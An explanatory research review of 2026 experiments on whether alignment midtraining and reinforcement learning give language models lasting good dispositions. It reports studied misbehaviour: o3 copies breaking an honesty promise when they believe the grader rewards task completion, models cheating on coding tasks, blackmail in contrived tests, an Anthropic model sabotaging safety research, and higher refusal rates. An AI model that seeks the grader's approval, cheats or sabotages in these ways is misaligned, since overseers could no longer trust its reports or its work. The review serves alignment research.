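The most direct test so far gave a disappointing result. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 experiment in which Tomek Korbak and others trained a much stronger model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, on the synthetic documents of Tice and colleagues. After normal pretraining, one copy was trained on 340 million tokens of good examples, another on the same amount of bad examples, and a third on neither. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other checkable problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

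On the original multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the earlier study. On more realistic tests, the order mostly disappeared. The copies with good and bad examples scored about the same in most conversations, and both did at least as well as the copy without extra documents. In tasks where the model acted on its own, such as programming problems it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores were statistically indistinguishable. However, the copy with good examples behaved better in a test that tempted it to blackmail, and the copy with bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare.

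Korbak and his co-authors suggest that either kind of document may draw the model's attention to questions of good conduct, so that it learns more from reinforcement. This could also explain why bad examples helped in the study by Tice and colleagues. If so, the subject of the documents would matter more than what they say about it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model takes its character from the conduct described in its training data.

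Kutasov and colleagues report the opposite for Claude. Training on their documents and stories improved its conduct, and the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. Claude's training isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's experiment, because it includes rewards for harmless behavior, and conduct improved during reinforcement learning even without the documents. Dispositions from pretraining persist more easily when later rewards support them than when later training consists of weeks of mathematics problems.

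Tice and his main co-authors belong to Geodesic Research, a nonprofit group in Cambridge, England. The group has since become more cautious about alignment pretraining. It now calls the method "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and says that replications have found models getting worse during extended reinforcement learning. It has also moved from full pretraining runs to midtraining, partly because AI companies find midtraining easier to adopt and partly because the group can then work with larger models that others have already pretrained.

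None of these studies tests early insertion followed by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers inserted their documents only after normal pretraining, and they note that earlier material might last better. Minder and colleagues found that it did on their dilemmas, but they list as an open problem whether the character they instilled early would survive reinforcement learning.

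## Whether reinforcement creates lasting dispositions

If reinforcement learning shapes a model as childhood shapes a person, rewarding good conduct in a few kinds of situation should improve it in many others, and the improvement should survive training that pushes the other way. Steven Byrnes, who rejects both comparisons, expects long training on checkable tasks to gradually make a model less decent. Several experiments from 2026 bear on these predictions, and the most ambitious came from OpenAI in June.

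### Rewards for good conduct

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5 percent of a model's reinforcement data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for good conduct. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on the standard mix of reinforcement tasks.

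Another language model wrote each conversation from a description of one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, and one of twelve fields, such as health or law. In an engineering conversation, a good reply might advise rolling out a risky firmware update in stages, and in a health conversation it might correct an unsupported medical claim. The researchers wanted difficult cases, with competing values or uncertain facts, in which neither a refusal nor ordinary helpfulness would be enough. Each conversation had its own criteria for scoring the reply.

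The model outscored the comparison model on new conversations of the same kind, 0.607 to 0.406. The more interesting test used 53 evaluations that the researchers had not built for this purpose, on subjects such as deception, cheating on programming tasks and mental health advice. The model did better on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

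In a narrower version, the 5 percent was all health conversations. That model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by 11.3 points on average. For example, it scored 40.0 percent for not cheating on impossible programming tasks, while the comparison model scored 13.6 percent. Another version left out health and science and still gave better answers on health. Good conduct can evidently spread from one field to another, much as bad conduct does in emergent misalignment.

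The rewards mattered as well as the conversations. Rewarding good conduct significantly improved the model's results on seven of ten representative evaluations. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten.

OpenAI scored the replies of both models and changed only the criteria, so the control doesn't show whether the model improved because it learned from its own replies. Testing that would require a copy trained to imitate the high-scoring replies. Until someone trains one, the persona selection model explains the results just as well.

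There is some evidence that good conduct in one area goes with good conduct in others, even without special training. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found that scores on different evaluations of conduct tended to rise and fall together. But the average correlation was only about 0.11, so a model that does well on one test may easily do badly on another.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more requests. The model refused 23.9 percent of requests on the evaluations and 2.7 percent in everyday conversation, against 13.2 percent and 1.5 percent for the comparison model. Refusals don't account for most of the gain, since the model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases in which both models answered. But the average gain was just 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations that used data from real use of OpenAI's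 products, so artificial tests may exaggerate the effect.

The model also scored 7.1 points higher on a software engineering benchmark, despite having slightly less ordinary training. Jagadeesh and colleagues take this as a sign that training in good conduct does not reduce ability. The result is still odd, because there is no obvious reason why training in honesty would improve programming. The two runs may have differed in some way that has little to do with conduct.

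In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main experiments with open models and their own data. They reproduced the core results on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B using only 100 training steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 replies per prompt, or about 51,000 scored replies in total. The effects were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to improve those models, and that newer models had less room for improvement.

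### Resistance to harmful training

A disposition that spreads to other fields isn't necessarily durable. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested durability by training models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and measuring how far their scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two rows below measure the quality of health advice, and the last three measure conduct more generally. The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

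| Evaluation | Fall after good-conduct rewards | Fall in the comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| General misalignment | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Alignment questions | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Model Spec compliance | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The harmful training made both models much worse at medicine, as intended. The damage also spread widely to the comparison model's other conduct, but much less in the model rewarded for good conduct. A person of settled character might similarly learn one bad professional habit without changing much in other ways.

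But unlike the earlier tests, this one used a comparison model that had not yet been through the reinforcement stage. The difference in the table could therefore come from the good-conduct rewards or from reinforcement learning of any kind, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. They could find out by giving the same harmful training to the model that had reinforcement only on ordinary tasks. If that model also resisted, reinforcement would seem to make whatever conduct a model already has harder to change, and the conduct itself could come from an earlier stage.

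A test with hostile prompts had a better control, because both models had received the same amount of reinforcement. A prompt that steered the models toward bad medical guidance lowered the ordinary model's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the score of the model with good-conduct rewards only from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful guidance helped both about equally. Rewards for good conduct therefore seem to make a model harder to steer toward bad behavior, at least within a conversation. It remains uncertain whether they also protect it from later training.

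### Imitation after pretraining

People who compare post-training to childhood usually mean the training on scored replies, not the supervised fine-tuning that comes first. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how models' values changed during post-training to see which part had the most influence.

Bhatia and colleagues started from four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, and asked each saved copy 550 questions on 11 subjects such as immigration and abortion. The copy answered each question five times, and GPT-4o judged how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the subject. They define a model's values as the average of these judgments.

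Fine-tuning changed the models' values quickly, and the direction of the change depended on the data. When the smallest Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and nearly peaked after 9 percent of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, became barely more neutral, and its probability of supporting immigration rose by 15 points.

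The researchers then applied three common methods of learning from preferences, using a standard set of paired answers. They concluded that these methods rarely change the values that fine-tuning has set, and they traced this to the pairs, in which the better and the worse answer usually express nearly the same values. The arithmetic of preference optimization makes the reason clearer. It raises log p(better answer) − log p(worse answer), and the probability of an answer is the probability of taking its stance times the probability of those particular words given the stance. The difference therefore splits into two parts:

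[log p(stance of better) − log p(stance of worse)] + [log p(words of better | stance) − log p(words of worse | stance)]

If both answers are neutral, the first bracket is zero however likely the model is to be neutral, and training doesn't directly push the model to change its stance. If the better answer supports immigration and the worse one opposes it, the first bracket is the log of the odds of support over opposition, and training raises those odds. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs whose answers clearly differed in values, preference optimization changed the models' values, and how much depended on the method.

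"Rarely" is slightly too strong for the study's data. One method, SimPO, raised the probability of supportive answers by 27 points on climate change and by 18 on immigration, which is more than Alpaca's 15. The results also concern opinions on public questions, which may be easier to shift than honesty, and the researchers did not test whether the values lasted through further training.

One of the three methods, PPO, is reinforcement learning with a scoring model trained on the pairs. On the three subjects for which Bhatia and colleagues list detailed figures, PPO moved the probabilities by at most 20 points. A scoring model trained on pairs with similar values learns little about which values to score higher, so it can't teach the language model much about values.

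Evidence from a much larger model supports the same conclusion. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), by two members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, builds on the team's finding that supervised fine-tuning causes many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. It examines three odd traits of a version of Gemini that had been through supervised fine-tuning only, including confusion about the date and a readiness to blackmail in a contrived test. These two traits came largely from the teacher, the model that had written the sample answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the traits, but deleting the prompts from the training data did not.

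Post-training can thus give a model lasting traits without anything like a parent's correction, so the importance of post-training is weaker evidence that reinforcement is the model's equivalent of childhood. However, GPT-3.5, which tended to answer neutrally or refuse, had itself learned from human feedback, so the neutrality that models picked up from WildChat's sample answers may have begun as something raters rewarded. Engels and Nanda suggest deliberately teaching a behavior to one model through reinforcement and then passing it on to another by imitation. In a model trained this way, it is hard to say whether imitation or reinforcement produced a disposition.

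### Siding with the grader

The reinforcement view also predicts that a model will come to seek its grader's approval. During training, such a model is indistinguishable from one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards that behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

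Two copies of a model were each trained on about 20 million tokens of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described only what each party rewards or prefers, never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. Including a second party matters because a model told only that its grader likes something may reasonably infer that users and developers like it too.

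Researchers tested early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish a programming task only by breaking that promise.

| Copy of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
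| Late | 87% | 9% |

For their main comparisons, Højmark and colleagues measured the gap in log-odds because a rate already close to 0 or 100 percent can't move much further. In the early copy, the odds of breaking the promise were 0.67 under one belief and 0.32 under the other, a ratio of about 2. In the late copy, they were 6.7 and 0.1, a ratio of about 68. The gaps in log-odds are the logarithms of these ratios, 0.75 and 4.2.

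The same tendency appeared when nothing moral was at stake. The researchers taught copies of the model that the grader and another party disagreed about programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 programming evaluations, the grader's average advantage grew during reinforcement, while the copies' choices between the preferences of users, leadership and an invented European law changed little. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

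These results support the prediction that reinforcement teaches a model to seek approval, and they count against the idea that it teaches the model to behave well regardless of approval. They fit the prediction of erosion less well. Testing Byrnes's theory requires copies from a long run without training in good conduct, which this run provides. But the late copy broke its promise less often than the early one when it believed the grader valued honesty. The largest change over the run was in how much the model's honesty depended on the grader. Before reading any documents, the late copy broke the promise nearly 87 percent of the time, and the early copy also broke it much more often than it did after reading either set.

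The effect may not be general. The tests mostly involve programming, where a long training run on checkable tasks gives a model the most reason to attend to its grader, and companies don't normally release models without safety training. The method can also fail on more recent models. GPT-5.5 recognized the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer.

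In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the finding on copies of Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement stage, but the effect did not appear. This could be because Olmo 3's reinforcement stage is probably much smaller than o3's, though OpenAI hasn't published the size of its run. Either way, reinforcement on checkable tasks doesn't always produce this disposition.

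### How unrewarded traits spread

The grader never rewarded the late copy of o3 for caring about graders as such. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) use George Price's 1970 equation for natural selection to explain how training can strengthen an unrewarded trait. Their example from nature is the widowbird. Males evolve longer tails because long tails go along with other qualities that help them breed, even though a longer tail does nothing for survival.

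Take a trait that a reply either has (s = 1) or lacks (s = 0), such as agreeing with a hint from the user. Let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of a reply. After the step, the share of replies with the trait is the average of ω × s over the old replies, so

change in the trait's share = average of (ω × s) − average of s = covariance of ω and s

The second equality holds because the probabilities sum to 1, which makes the average of ω equal to 1. A trait therefore becomes more common whenever the replies that have it tend to gain probability, for whatever reason.

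Suppose a model is trained with a grader that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model follows the user's hint on 20 percent of questions and works out the answer itself on the rest, getting 40 percent of those right. Each training step multiplies a reply's probability by 1 plus half the difference between its score and the model's average score. If the hints are right 75 percent of the time, the average score is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.47. Replies that follow the hint become 1.14 times as likely on average, and their share rises from 20 to 22.8 percent in one step. With the same grader, if the hints are right only 10 percent of the time, the average score is 0.34, the factor is 0.88, and the share falls to 17.6 percent.

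Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, rewarding only correct answers. They varied how often the hints were right, from 10 to 90 percent of the time, across versions of the training. They then asked 512 questions with wrong hints and checked whether changing the hint changed the answer. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Price's equation closely predicted how the tendency to follow hints grew during training.

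This is fairly direct evidence that rewarding success can damage conduct, in this case the habit of sticking to a correct calculation when the user is wrong. It also complicates Byrnes's prediction, which attributes most of the harm to tasks that a model can pass by cheating. The grader here worked correctly. Deferring to the user earned reward because the hints were often good, and the model kept deferring when they weren't. Still, a tiny model doing arithmetic is very different from a capable one that gradually becomes dishonest. The Anthropic model that sabotaged safety research after learning to cheat on coding tasks is closer to that case, but its tasks had loopholes.

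*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework. It separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it on several models and training setups. They want to find which pressure makes a bad trait spread, so that developers can remove the cause instead of training against the symptom. The framework would also help settle the dispute over o3 and Olmo 3, since researchers could measure whether the pressure toward pleasing graders was weaker in Olmo's training or absent.

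The post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even when it starts out very rare. As a simplified illustration, suppose a model has a separate habit for each kind of exercise, and also a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. The strategy starts 10,000 times weaker than any of the habits, and each successful exercise multiplies the weight of whatever produced the success by 1.01. If all 1,000 exercises are of one kind, the habit and the strategy grow equally, and the strategy stays 10,000 times weaker. If the exercises are split evenly among 20 kinds, each habit is reinforced by only 50 of them and grows by a factor of 1.6, while the strategy is reinforced by all 1,000, grows by a factor of about 21,000, and ends up stronger than any of the habits. A child who moves between many strict teachers might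 similarly learn to work out what each teacher wants.

The traits a model has before reinforcement also matter, because a common trait gets more chances to earn a reward than a rare one. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A trait that pretraining or supervised fine-tuning makes modestly more common could therefore become much more common during reinforcement, provided that it correlates with success.

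How much these effects matter depends partly on how much developers use reinforcement. Soubki and colleagues say the computing power devoted to it is growing rapidly, and Højmark and colleagues write that the leading companies are scaling it up massively, but neither group gives its share of the total. There seems to be no reliable public figure for the most capable models. Sutskever's remark that reinforcement had overtaken pretraining is a year old.

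### How much experience it takes to undo a norm

Thomas Brennan, a legal scholar, and the economists Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao approach durability with a mathematical model. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, imagine an agent that repeatedly faces a choice between finishing a task and observing a rule of conduct. Each time, its environment rewards one of the two. The agent simply counts the rewards and acts accordingly:

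probability of breaking the rule = (1 + rewards for breaking it) / (2 + all rewards so far)

Before any experience, the agent's probability of breaking the rule is one half. After 100 rewards for observing the rule, it falls to 1/102, or about 1 percent. If the agent then moves to a training environment that rewards only finished tasks, 100 rewards for breaking the rule bring the probability back to 101/202, or one half. An agent with 1,000 rewards for observing the rule would need 1,000 rewards for breaking it to return to one half.

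Good conduct starts to decline much sooner than that. The table shows the step by which an evaluator who checks one decision per step is more likely than not to have seen a violation.

| Rewards for good conduct | Contrary rewards to reach even odds | First violation likely after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

The last column grows slowly because small risks add up. After n rewards for good conduct, the chance of a violation at the kth contrary step is roughly k/n, so the expected number of violations in the first k steps is about k²/2n. The chance of having seen none falls to one half when that number reaches 0.69, at a k of about the square root of 1.4n. An agent with 1,000 good rewards will probably produce a violation within 4 steps if 100 copies act at once and the evaluator checks them all. A company whose model serves millions of people would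 notice the first lapses long before the model's usual conduct had changed.

Brennan and colleagues call the learning of good conduct in this model socialization, but the model has no special period like childhood. As in Bayesian updating, the order of experiences makes no difference. Pretraining could still have a lasting influence by setting the starting point. If the agent begins with the equivalent of 10,000 observations in favor of the rule and then receives 100 rewards for good conduct, it takes 10,099 contrary rewards to reach even odds. Pretraining and reinforcement would then have the same kind of influence and differ only in amount.

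The counting agent also keeps a separate tally for each situation, so what it learns about health would not affect how it behaves when programming. OpenAI's results contradict this prediction. Brennan and colleagues offer a version that uses experience from similar situations, but they don't explain how an agent learns which situations are similar, which is most of what one would want to know about character.

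They also consider a learner that forgets, moving a tenth of the way toward the latest reward each time. Seven contrary rewards bring it past even odds, however long its good upbringing lasted, since 1 − 0.9⁷ is 0.52. To find out which learner neural networks resemble, they trained small networks on 144 situations that differed in the value of the task and the importance of the rule. In 60 of these, people never rewarded breaking the rule. Each network was trained on every situation about 139 times under human rewards, then about 21 times in an environment that always rewarded completing the task.

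Some networks learned only from the newest observation, while others also replayed examples from their whole history. Among networks trained to predict which action the environment would reward, those without replay broke the rule more than 97 percent of the time after only three or four contrary experiences per situation. Those with replay broke it 12 percent of the time after 21 such experiences, almost the same as the counting agent's 13 percent.

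Networks trained by reinforcement also needed replay to keep following the rule. Those with replay still followed it every time, while those without replay broke it every time after 10 contrary experiences. Good conduct therefore got little lasting protection from the fact that a network can earn rewards only for actions it takes.

Reinforcement had another effect on conduct that people reward only some of the time. Suppose they reward finishing the task in 80 percent of cases and observing the rule in 20 percent. A network trained to predict rewards, with replay, comes to finish the task about 80 percent of the time. A network trained by reinforcement comes to finish it always, because that earns the most reward, and the rule disappears from its conduct in that situation. Brennan and colleagues argue that the mixture is better for a population of copies that all face the same case at once,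 if copies that choose wrongly don't survive. When a share f of the copies finishes the task, the population's long-run growth depends on

0.8 × log f + 0.2 × log(1 − f)

which is largest when f is 0.8. If every copy always finished the task, the first case that called for the rule would wipe them all out. This result depends on the harsh penalty, and with milder ones it can be best for every copy to act the same way.

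Brennan and colleagues don't claim that language models work like their small networks. They propose testing this by training an open model under human rewards and task-only rewards in both orders, with and without replay. The earlier safety examples that Minder and colleagues mixed into their chemistry training worked like small-scale replay. OpenAI's model also had a kind of replay, because conversations about good conduct made up 5 percent of its data throughout the reinforcement run. If its developers removed that 5 percent and continued with ordinary tasks, its conduct would be expected to decline slowly if it behaved like the counting agent, and suddenly if it behaved like the forgetful network.
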